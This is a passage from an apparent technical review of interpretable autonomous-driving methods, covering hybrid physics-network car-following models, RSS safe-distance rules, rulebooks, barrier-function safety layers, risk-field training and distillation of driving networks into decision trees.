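| Learned correction | the equation plus the network | the equation's share and the size of the correction |
| Penalty in training | the network | only the output |

Penalizing a network during training for violating a physical equation can make its predictions more plausible, but nothing enforces the equation once training ends. *Hybrid Physics and Deep Learning Model for Interpretable Vehicle State Prediction* (Baier, Boukhers and Staab, 2021) concludes that the penalty does not improve interpretability. *Explainable data-driven modeling via mixture of experts* (Leoni, Breschi and colleagues, 2024) notes that such models are often still black boxes.

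### What a cap guarantees

Engineers can limit a learned correction without understanding the network that computes it. For the Intelligent Driver Model, a cap of 0.5 m/s² looks like this:

$$\dot{v} = \dot{v}_{\text{IDM}} + 0.5 \tanh\big(g(x)\big)$$

The network $g$ can use any input, including camera images, but tanh always lies between −1 and 1. In the braking example, the car therefore always brakes at between 1.77 and 2.77 m/s², even if the network receives images unlike any in its training data. The table shows the effect of the same limits in other situations. Its two gaps are those that would result if the correction stayed at one end of its range.

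| Situation | Equation alone | With capped correction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m behind a vehicle doing 15 m/s | −2.27 m/s² | −2.77 to −1.77 m/s² |
| 40 m behind a vehicle doing 20 m/s | +0.24 m/s² | −0.26 to +0.74 m/s² |
| Steady gap behind a vehicle doing 15 m/s | 25.3 m | 21.7 to 31.5 m |
| Gap behind a stationary vehicle | 2.0 m | 1.7 to 2.4 m |

So a faulty network could make the car follow somewhat too closely, but couldn't make it ignore the vehicle ahead. The correction is still unexplained, even with the cap, and in the second row the network alone determines whether the car brakes or speeds up. A tight cap also limits how much the network can fix, and here it can't reduce the braking to candidate B's 1.25 m/s².

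### Ships, quadcopters and racing cars

Baier and colleagues used such a cap in a hybrid predictor of a vehicle's future speeds and turning rates. A physical part predicts the next state from the current state and the controls. An LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, then predicts the remaining error. They tested the predictor on a simulated patrol ship and a real quadcopter, but not on a car.

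The ship data covered 96 hours of simulated sailing in random wind and waves. Each model received one minute of data and predicted the next 15 minutes. Every prediction became the input for the next one, so early errors grew and could ruin the training. Baier and colleagues therefore trained the network first on the true state at every step and later on its own predictions. With a linear regression as the physical part, this cut the trajectory error from 1,674 m to 273 m.

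| Model | Ship trajectory error |
|---|---|
| Regression without a network | 1,147 m |
| LSTM alone | 290 m |
| Basic equations of motion + LSTM | 401 m |
| Equations with propeller and rudder + LSTM | 317 m |
| Linear regression + LSTM | 273 m |
| Basic equations + linear regression + LSTM | 269 m |

Limiting the LSTM to about 15% of the physical part's usual output range left the accuracy of the regression hybrid nearly unchanged. But the limit applies to each step, and 15 minutes contain 900 steps, so small corrections can add up to a different course. The best hybrids used a linear regression in their physical part, and its coefficients come from data and need not correspond to masses or forces. Hybrids with only textbook equations in that part did worse than the LSTM alone.

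On recordings of acrobatic indoor flights, the LSTM on its own predicted the quadcopter's path over one second with an error of 0.02 m. The error was 0.05 m for the hybrids and 0.09 m for a regression. The hybrids' error was thus more than twice the LSTM's, although Baier and colleagues call the hybrids slightly worse.

More recent work has moved to full-size racing cars. In *DynSSM*, Arrafi, Ali and colleagues (2026) use a network to adjust the tyre and vehicle parameters within fixed limits, then add a learned correction. They trained the model on three laps of a track in Indiana and tested it on two laps in Las Vegas, predicting one time step ahead.

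| Version | Error in sideways speed (m/s) | Error in turning rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Equations with fixed parameters | 0.124 | 0.044 |
| Network alone | 0.123 | 0.066 |
| Fixed parameters + correction | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Adjusted parameters, no correction | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Adjusted parameters + correction | 0.019 | 0.007 |

The combination performs clearly better than either part alone. Its advantage over Deep Dynamics was large for a single step but small for position, where the average error over 0.6 seconds was 0.151 m, compared with 0.155 m for Deep Dynamics.

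In *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements*, Zhou and Köhler (2026) added a neural network to a standard tyre-force formula and cut the prediction error on real racecar data by about 31%. A competing method that continually adjusted the parameters did slightly better, perhaps because tyres and track conditions change during a run. *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity* (2026) also estimates how uncertain its corrections are.

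### Fitting the equation to individual drivers

Human drivers differ in the speeds and gaps they prefer. Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*, fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to individual drivers without using a neural network. Their particle filter works as follows:

1. It starts with many guesses, each consisting of a desired speed and an amount of randomness in the driver's acceleration.
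2. It uses each guess to predict the vehicle's next position.
3. It gives more weight to guesses whose predictions fit the recording.
4. It draws a new set of guesses according to these weights, varies them slightly and repeats the process.

The tests simulated 20 vehicles for five seconds in each of 30 scenes, 15 from a congested American highway (the NGSIM dataset) and 15 from freer-flowing German motorways (HighD). GAIL is a black-box network trained to imitate drivers.

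| Driver model | Position error, NGSIM | Position error, HighD | Collisions, NGSIM | Collisions, HighD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle filter | 5.9 m | 8.0 m | 0 | 0 |
| Default parameters | 27.8 m | 18.3 m | 0 | 0 |
| One set of parameters fitted in advance | 7.3 m | 35.1 m | 0 | 0 |
| GAIL | 10.4 m | 13.6 m | 53 | 15 |
| Constant speed | 6.2 m | 2.4 m | 113 | 0 |

The equation prevented collisions regardless of its parameter values. The filter's accuracy was less impressive, because predictions that assumed constant speed were nearly as accurate in congestion and more than three times as accurate on the German motorways. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect that the problem lay in the time gap and minimum gap, which they had left at default values.

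The equation's safety also depends on its assumptions. On recordings of merging traffic, the plain equation often produced collisions because it doesn't account for vehicles in the merging lane. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a version with an extra parameter for how readily a driver yields, and it had no collisions after filtering. When they showed 21 people real and simulated merging, the viewers told the two apart only about 56% of the time.

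Later models combine fitted parameters with corrections. *Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) estimates a range of plausible parameters for each driver and adds a random acceleration, which may persist from one moment to the next. *A phase-aware AI car-following model for electric vehicles with adaptive cruise control* (2025) learns separate corrections for speeding up and braking.

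### When the parameters lose their meaning

A fitted time gap of 1.5 s is useful to an engineer only if it describes how the driver behaves. Adding a flexible neural network to the physical equation can make the fitted value stop describing the driver, even when the predictions stay accurate.

Suppose the driver in the example brakes at 2.27 m/s². With a time gap of 1.5 s, the equation gives this value without a correction. With a time gap of 1.0 s, it gives only −1.22 m/s², but the network can add the missing −1.05 m/s². Without the network, recordings of other scenes would reveal that the time gap was wrong. A network with no limit on the size of its correction can hide the error by learning a different correction for every scene.

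Takeishi and Kalousis (2022), in *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models*, prove this in general. Let $L(\theta, \phi)$ be the prediction error on the training data, with physical parameters $\theta$ and network weights $\phi$. If the network can approximate any continuous function, then for any other parameters $\theta'$ there are weights $\phi'$ such that

$$\big| L(\theta, \phi) - L(\theta', \phi') \big| < \varepsilon$$

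however small $\varepsilon$ is. The new weights simply absorb the difference between the two versions of the equation. Prediction error alone therefore can't identify the physical parameters, a failure that engineers call non-identifiability. A cap narrows the choice but doesn't remove it. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², any time gap from about 1.27 to 1.71 s could still fit the braking example exactly.

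The proof covers designs in which the network can change the equation's output. If the network only sets parameters, the equation computes the final output, and *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics* (2025) points out that the model then cannot bypass it. But the parameters may still be wrong. Zhou and Köhler tested this on a simulated racecar whose 16 physical parameters they knew. A method with constant parameters and one with a parameter-setting network predicted about equally well, but their parameters were off by an average of 23% and 162%, respectively, even though both had used a starting model within 5% of the truth. Zhou and Köhler's own method, which estimates the car's unmeasured motion together with the parameters, got within 7.5% but took almost five hours instead of minutes.

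Arrafi and colleagues' results give similar reason for caution. They limited the car's yaw inertia, its resistance to turning, to between 500 and 2,000 kg m², and the network's estimates averaged 1,999.7. That average probably reflects the upper limit more than the car, and the high value may be compensating for an error elsewhere.

The usual remedy is to minimise $L + \lambda R$, where $R$ penalises some unwanted behaviour of the network, most often large corrections. Takeishi and Kalousis show that the choice of $R$ can determine which solution is found. They generated data from $\sin x + \cos x$ and fitted the equation $a \sin(x + c)$ plus a network. Penalising large corrections gives $a = \sqrt{2}$ and $c = \pi/4$, so the equation fits the data by itself and the network's correction is zero. Requiring the two parts to be uncorrelated and equally large gives two other solutions that fit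 the data equally well, one where the equation produces the sine and the network produces the cosine, and one where these roles are swapped.

Takeishi and Kalousis therefore postpone the choice of parameters:

1. They give the network the physical parameters as an extra input, so that it can adapt its correction to them.
2. They train it with parameter values drawn at random from a plausible range.
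3. They then plot the penalty $R$ against the parameter values, without retraining. A clear minimum supports a particular value, and a flat line means that nobody should interpret that parameter.

In a test on measurements of plankton and their predators, the penalty on the neural network's corrections had apparent minima for three parameters but was nearly flat for the prey's growth rate. An engineer could apply the same method to the Intelligent Driver Model by plotting how much correction the network needs at each time gap from 1 to 2 s. The method can show which parameters are unreliable, but it can't determine which penalty is right. In a simulated chemical reaction, the common penalty on large corrections did not identify the true parameter values.

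In *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, Takeishi (2026) instead looks for solutions that still predict well after small changes to the network's weights, on the reasoning that a network must be more finely tuned to compensate for wrong physical parameters. In a wind-tunnel test, this reduced the parameter error by 97% compared with ordinary training but the prediction error by only 4%, so the improvement would have been hard to notice from predictions alone. Takeishi acknowledges that the method still doesn't guarantee the correct value. *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models* (2026) proposes meta-learning, or learning across many related tasks, as another solution.

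### Equations for motion, networks for the scene

These methods work far better for vehicle motion and car-following than for understanding a scene. The survey *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) lists vehicle applications such as tyre forces, cornering stiffness and shock absorbers, for which engineers have had equations for decades. They have no comparable equation for finding a cyclist in a camera image or predicting from a pedestrian's posture whether they will step off the kerb. Even on the motorway, the Intelligent Driver Model responds only to the vehicle ahead. *Argus* (2025) describes it as a typical component of rule-based driving models that is of limited use for avoiding hazards.

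Perception errors also affect the equation's output. If the perception network overestimates the 40 m gap by 3.2 m, the car brakes at 1.77 m/s² instead of 2.27. This difference of 0.5 m/s² equals the largest correction the cap allows. If the network reports a gap of 60 m, the car brakes at 0.34 m/s². If it misses the vehicle, the braking term disappears and the car accelerates at 1.2 m/s².

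## Putting traffic and safety rules around a learned planner

A car that drives by the Intelligent Driver Model can do little beyond what the equation describes. Engineers can instead let a neural network drive and check its proposals with readable rules. The rules may reject a trajectory, rank several trajectories, or correct a command before it reaches the brakes and steering. Engineers can also use rules only during training.

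| Use of the rules | Effect in the braking example |
|---|---|
| Filter | rejects candidate A (keep speed) because the gap is too short |
| Ordered list | ranks A below B (brake) because a safe gap outranks progress |
| Correction layer | changes A's command from holding speed to braking |
| Training signal | penalises the network for preferring A in recorded scenes |

### Rejecting a trajectory that follows too closely

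"Keep a safe distance" is too vague for a computer to apply. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a precise version called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The paper came from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas, starting from common-sense rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken".

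They wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. If society accepts at most one death per billion hours of automated driving, demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to repeat the drive after every change to the planner.

The rule for following distance assumes a bad case. The vehicle ahead suddenly brakes at up to $b_{\text{lead}}$. During a response time $\rho$, the car behind may still be accelerating at up to $a$, and after that it brakes at no less than $b_{\text{own}}$. The minimum gap that avoids a collision is

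$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\,b_{\text{lead}}}\right)$$

In the braking example, $v$ is 20 m/s and $v_{\text{lead}}$ is 15 m/s. Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.5 s, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\text{own}}$ is 4 m/s² and $b_{\text{lead}}$ is 8 m/s²:

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 14.1 = 51.3 \text{ m}$$

The car covers 10.25 m before it starts to brake and another 55.1 m before it stops, while the vehicle ahead needs 14.1 m to stop. The car therefore needs a gap of about 51 m. The gap is 40 m, so the filter rejects candidate A.

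It rejects candidate B too. When the gap is too short, RSS requires the car to brake at 4 m/s² or more after the response time, until the gap is long enough again. B brakes at only 1.25 m/s², which would leave the gap too short for about 3.2 seconds. A car obeying the rule would brake at 4 m/s² for about 0.8 seconds, slowing to about 17 m/s. Separate rules for sideways movement determine whether the car could change lanes instead (C).

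If a filter rejects every candidate, the system needs a fallback. *Argus* monitors an end-to-end model during driving. If Argus detects a hazard, it switches to a controller based on the Intelligent Driver Model.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds in this way never hits the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle brakes no harder than $b_{\text{lead}}$ and doesn't reverse. If the gap is safe now, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous moment. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions.

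The proof doesn't cover the car in the example because it should have responded 2.3 seconds earlier, when the gap fell below 51.3 m. If the vehicle ahead braked at 8 m/s² now, and the car held its speed for half a second and then braked at 4 m/s², the car would hit the vehicle at about 7 m/s. Braking at 4.6 m/s² instead would still avoid the collision.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed braking values.

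| Own braking (m/s²) | Lead braking (m/s²) | Required gap | Is 40 m enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 51.3 m | no |
| 3 | 8 | 69.7 m | no |
| 5 | 8 | 40.3 m | no |
| 6 | 8 | 32.9 m | yes |
| 4 | 6 | 46.6 m | no |
| 4 | unlimited | 65.4 m | no |

Assuming harder braking by the vehicle ahead makes the guarantee cover more situations but forces the car to follow at a greater distance. In the bottom row, the car treats every moving vehicle as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values, and they allow for different values on wet or icy roads.

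With the values in the top row, RSS would require a gap of 40.4 m even if both vehicles were travelling at 20 m/s. The Intelligent Driver Model's desired gap in that situation was only 32 m, and it would have made the car accelerate. Both formulas are readable, but they give different answers about whether the car is too close.

Other traffic rules need similar choices. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns parts of the UK Highway Code into checks on speed, following distance and priority. Its required stopping distance is a base distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle. If the base were 50 m and the factors were 2 for a wet road and 1.5 for fog, the required distance would be 100 m. One could argue for multiplying by both factors, which would give 150 m. An engineer who disagrees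 with the formula can at least find the line responsible.

### Ranking trajectories by an ordered list of rules

Sometimes a car has to break one rule to obey another. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for handling these conflicts, developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, and the rulebook specifies which rules take priority over others. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone at least slows down.

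Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. The table applies three possible rules to the candidates in the example, assuming the left lane is clear.

| Candidate | Below the RSS gap after 4 s | Lane lines crossed | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep lane and speed | 31.3 m | 0 | 0 m |
| B: brake to 15 m/s | 0 m | 0 | 10 m |
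| C: move to the left lane | 0 m | 1 | 0 m |

If keeping the gap has the highest priority, the planner rejects A however much progress it makes. The car then brakes if staying in lane outranks progress, or changes lane if progress ranks higher. A rulebook may leave those two priorities unordered, in which case the planner can choose either B or C.

A weighted sum, by contrast, lets a gain in one measure make up for a loss in another. The PDM score does this with progress and time to collision, which it weights equally. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that weighting rules amounts to treating them as equally important, and that a rulebook can combine groups of equally important rules with strict priorities. A drawback of strict priorities is that when the top rule uses a continuous measure, a trajectory that reduces the gap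 shortfall by a centimetre beats a far more comfortable one, unless the rule ignores such small differences.

One of Censi and colleagues' planning experiments shows how much the order of the rules can matter. They made a car travelling at 9.5 m/s plan as if two vehicles had appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and limited its braking so that it had to hit one of them. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path left more room to slow down. When collisions for which the car was at fault had higher priority, it stayed in its lane, even though this meant a faster impact with a vehicle driving the wrong way. Many people would object to one of these choices, and Censi and colleagues argue that regulations should set such priorities after public debate, rather than engineers setting them alone.

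nuTonomy used the rulebooks with a planner that searched a graph of possible paths, but the same order can rank a network's candidates. The company's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen priority groups, including "do not scare farm animals".

A fixed order may not suit every road, either. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives rules different priorities in different situations, such as dense traffic, where hesitation can confuse other drivers. It also describes an algorithm that swaps the priorities of rule groups until the ranking best matches human preferences. The resulting list is still readable, but its order then comes from human ratings instead of an argument that a regulator can assess.

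### Moving a command to the nearest safe one

A correction layer keeps the network's command if it is safe and otherwise changes it as little as possible. One way to define "safe" is with a control barrier function, a margin $b$ that is positive while the car is safe. The layer solves a small optimisation problem at every time step:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u\,(u - u_{\text{net}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{b} + p\,b \ge 0$$

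Here $u_{\text{net}}$ is the network's command, $\dot{b}$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $p$ is a positive number. The constraint lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

In the braking example, let the margin $b$ be the gap minus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds, or 40 − 30 = 10 m. At constant speed, the margin shrinks at 5 m/s. If $p$ is 0.2 per second, it is allowed to shrink at only 2 m/s. Braking at 2 m/s² makes up the difference, because each m/s of lost speed adds 1.5 m to the margin, so the layer changes A's command from 0 to −2.0 m/s². If $p$ is 0.5 per second, the margin is allowed to shrink at 5 m/s. The layer then leaves A's command unchanged at first and later brakes gradually, at no more than about 1.1 m/s² if the vehicle ahead holds its speed.

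*Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds such a layer, BarrierNet, into a driving network and trains the two together. The network sets $p$ from the camera image, which makes the car less conservative than a fixed value would. Because $p$ changes with the image, someone reading the constraint can't tell from it how early the car will brake.

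They tested it in a simulator that generates camera views from real recordings, with a vehicle in the car's path.

| Version | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| Network without obstacle constraints | 53% |
| With constraints, obstacle position estimated from the camera | 28% |
| With constraints, true obstacle position | 3% |

Xiao and colleagues call their system "safety guaranteed", but the guarantee applies to an idealised car that knows where the obstacle is. Most of the remaining crashes came from wrong estimates, especially of how far the obstacle was to the left or right. They suggest that the last 3% may come from mismatches between the equations and the simulated vehicle, and from what happens between time steps. They also drove a real Lexus, mostly with virtual obstacles, and for those tests they report the car's paths instead of crash rates.

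The more recent *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a guard to TFv6, an end-to-end model for the CARLA simulator, without retraining it. The guard has five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. The obstacle rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance. Each rule limits either the throttle and brake or the steering, and the guard changes the model's command to the nearest one that satisfies all the limits. An engineer can trace every correction to the rule that caused it.

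They tested it on Bench2Drive and on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 paired routes in which the same hazard appears once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones.

| Test | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | 79.5 → 80.0 | 70.7% → 81.3% |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | 90.2 → 86.7 | 93.3% → 92.3% |
| Bench2Drive | 94.5 → 89 | 99.0% → 94.8% |

Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, but infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reasonably argue that benchmarks should no longer treat a cautious stop and a crash as comparable failures. But the losses on familiar roads show that the guard often intervenes when the network was driving well. The Fail2Drive scores without the guard come from a public leaderboard, while those with it come from the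 researchers' own runs, so differences between the runs may account for part of the change.

The nearest safe command may also keep the vehicle from making progress. When TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car and the route timed out, because a guard can't generate a better path. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same problem in robots, which can stay safely beside an obstacle without getting past it. Its remedy keeps the hard safety constraint and adds a preference for commands that follow a route around the obstacle.

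### Turning rules into training labels

Rules can also teach the network and then stay behind when the car drives off. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did this with DRiF, a planner that learns a map of risk seen from above. Formulas for risk usually depend on hand-picked coefficients, and nobody can measure whether a spot on the road has a risk of 0.6 or 0.7. People agree more easily that one spot is riskier than another, so DRiF learns only comparisons:

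1. A program samples 300 points per recorded frame, half of them at random from reachable lanes and the rest by strategies that favour places relevant to the plan, such as the car's future path and the paths of other road users.
2. It puts each point in the highest class that applies. The highest is for places where the car and another road user would be at the same time, the next for places where their paths cross at different times, and the lowest for places that another road user will occupy.
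3. It compares pairs of points by class, and by a more detailed score if the classes are equal.
4. The network predicts a risk $\hat{r}$ for each point, and training penalises it for getting the order wrong.

The penalty for a pair is

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - y_{ij}(\hat{r}_i - \hat{r}_j)\big)$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if point $i$ is riskier and −1 if point $j$ is, and $\gamma$ is the difference the network should reach. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the network gives 0.4 to a point where candidate A would run into the vehicle ahead and 0.6 to a point in the empty left lane. The penalty is 0.7. It falls to zero once the first point scores at least 0.5 higher than the other.

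Tian and colleagues tested DRiF on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. TF++ was the strongest earlier model in their comparison, and PDM-Lite is an expert program that receives the true state of the simulation.

| Planner | Driving score | Success rate | Routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 45.8 | 16.4% | 49.1% |
| TF++, one frame | 84.4 | 69.1% | 20.5% |
| DRiF, one frame | 85.2 | 67.3% | 25.5% |
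| TF++, four frames | 85.7 | 69.1% | 22.7% |
| DRiF, four frames | 88.8 | 75.9% | 15.9% |
| PDM-Lite | 97.0 | 92.3% | 3.6% |

With four frames, DRiF completed 15 more routes successfully than TF++. With one frame, it had a lower success rate and more routes with collisions, so the labels seem to help only when the network's input shows how things move. Learning comparisons worked better than learning the rule-based scores directly, which gave a driving score of 85.4.

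When Tian and colleagues removed the risk labels, the driving score dropped to 62.4. This drop overstates what the labels contribute, because TF++ scored 85.7 without them. The version without labels had also lost its object-detection training in the second half, so it could learn about its surroundings only from the road map. The labelled version's lead of about 3 points over TF++ is a better guide to the labels' contribution.

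None of this guarantees safe driving on the road. Training reduces the average penalty over recorded scenes, but the network can still make a large error in one of them or in a scene outside the training data. Training also balances the risk penalty against other aims, such as copying the expert driver. Once the car is driving, no program checks the plan against a rule. DRiF still collided on 35 of the 220 routes. Its planner doesn't use the risk map as an input, because the map is a side branch like the one in PARA-Drive.

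Combining training with guidance at run time doesn't remove the problem either. *DriveSafer* (2026) uses both and reduced the number of NAVSIM scenes with a score of zero by 48%. Guan and colleagues point out that most published end-to-end planners offer improvements in test results like this one instead of formal guarantees, and they expect practical systems to need checks while driving.

### What companies say they have built

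Several companies describe pairing a learned planner with a separate check, mostly in blog posts and on product pages. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gives some of the most detailed accounts. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of Waymo's large driving model exchange feature vectors, but the model also outputs objects and road layouts that software can use to validate a plan. A separate layer in the car then verifies the trajectories. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company published this account after deadly incidents involving pets.

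Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai explains the caution about single end-to-end models by saying that even the best AI models "still hallucinate".

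Waymo also describes the checking layer as AI-based, with techniques such as reinforcement learning. People may therefore be able to read the limits but not the computation that checks a trajectory against them. Waymo calls the layer independent, but according to the 2025 post, the driving model produces signals for validating trajectories. If the check relies on those signals, one mistake could affect both the model and the check.

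Mobileye still lists RSS among its technologies. Its *Physical AI* page describes "Compound AI", which divides driving into components such as sensing, planning and acting, each with its own model or models. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the company is adding a slower layer for understanding context and keeping it separate from fast, safety-critical decisions.

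According to Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the company's Halos system pairs the Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. This is a sensible precaution because the explanation Alpamayo writes for its driving is a poor guide to the path it will take, and a check on the path does not depend on that explanation.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published its design in *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024). The system proposes many trajectories and ranks them, mostly by what it has learned from expert drivers. The system must always follow some rules, which Aurora calls invariants. They cover clear laws, such as stopping at red lights, and rare events for which there is little data, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way on a motorway. Bagnell notes that engineers can write "don't depart the roadway" only if the system has a meaningful representation of the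 roadway.

Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, predicts that companies with purely end-to-end systems will end up patching them with ad hoc code, for instance to stop them from copying human drivers who roll through stop signs. Aurora has a commercial interest in that prediction, though the guard on TFv6 is a tidier version of such a patch.

These are all the companies' own descriptions, and outside evidence about the checks is thin. According to Mobileye's *AV Safety* page, TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified Mobileye's safety approach in May 2026 for cars that drive themselves without a human standing by. The certification is an outside judgement of the approach and doesn't measure how many collisions it prevents. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have, but the figure covers the whole system and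 can't show what the checking layer contributes. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often the layer overrules the planner, how often it is right to do so, and what the car does next. In Motional's track test, a separate braking procedure stopped the car for a cyclist the planner had ignored, but this is a single example.

### Perception errors, conflicts and unexplained proposals

Perception errors affect these rules just as they affect the Intelligent Driver Model. If the network reports a gap of 60 m when the true gap is 40 m, the filter lets the car hold its speed. Such errors can raise the crash rate, which for BarrierNet was 3% with true positions and 28% with estimated ones.

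The guard on TFv6 also uses a separate sensor, radar, to detect solid objects of any kind, which let it brake for things the network failed to recognise. But it still relies on the network for the planned path. When that path swerves around an obstacle, the guard checks a narrower corridor to avoid blocking the manoeuvre. This can weaken the check when the network has misjudged the swerve.

Conflicts between rules are easier to handle if every rule only limits acceleration, because the car can then satisfy them all by obeying the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS this way because a rule requiring the car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind could contradict the rule to brake for the vehicle in front. As a result, the following-distance rule requires the car to brake at 4 m/s² even with a lorry close behind. The constraints in a barrier layer can also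 conflict, leaving no command within the limits of the brakes and steering that satisfies them all.

Even a correct check explains only part of the decision. After the filter rejects candidate A, the log could show "gap 40.0 m, required gap 51.3 m", and anyone could repeat the calculation, but the log would not show why the network proposed A. The network may have failed to detect the vehicle, estimated its speed wrongly or been trained on drivers who follow too closely, and each fault needs a different fix. If the gap were 80 m, both A and B would satisfy the following-distance rule for the full four seconds, and only the network's unexplained scores would determine whether the car braked.

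## Driving policies written as trees, programs and small networks

Some researchers replace the part of the planner that chooses what the car does, rather than checking a network's choices with rules. They use a decision tree, a short program or a very small network, which a person can in principle read in full. Most of these are policies, meaning functions that turn a description of the current situation directly into an action such as "brake at 1 m/s²", without scoring trajectories.

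### Copying a network into a tree

Deep networks are much easier to train by trial and error than decision trees, so engineers often train a network first and then copy it into a tree. They call this distillation. In the simplest version, they let the network drive, record each situation with the action the network took, and fit a tree to the recordings.

Such a tree can match nearly every recorded decision and still drive badly. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the network's usual path, where the recordings contain few examples, so the next error tends to be larger. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by letting the tree drive and recording what the network would have done in the situations the tree reaches. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, compared the two methods on a simulated lane-keeping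 task. A 256-leaf tree fitted only to the network's own driving scored −359, while a 16-leaf tree trained with DAgger scored 395, against 478 for the network.

DAgger treats all copying errors alike, although some cost far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, changed this with an algorithm called VIPER:

1. The network drives, and the algorithm records each situation and the network's action.
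2. It gives each situation a weight for how much a wrong action there could cost.
3. It draws a sample in which heavily weighted situations appear more often, and fits a tree to it.
4. The tree drives, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each new situation, and the algorithm adds these to the data.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, it keeps the tree that performs best.

The weight of a situation $s$ is

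$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected future reward if the network carries on as usual, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward if the car takes action $a$ once and the network then carries on. Suppose that in the braking example $V$ is 100 and the worst action, accelerating hard, would lower the expected reward to 20. The weight is 80. On an empty motorway the worst action might cost only 2, so the sample would contain the braking scene 40 times as often.

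Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on games and simple control tasks, not on driving. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (tests or final actions) to play the video game Pong perfectly, while DAgger needed one of 7,967. On a simulated running robot, the VIPER tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, slightly below the network's 4,189.

The size advantage may depend on the kind of tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that weighted and unweighted trees of equal size played Pong about equally well on average, perhaps because its trees could combine several inputs in one test. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) credits VIPER with a proven bound on how much reward the tree can lose, but the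 proof requires a type of training loss that decision trees don't have, and Bastani and colleagues call their tree version a heuristic.

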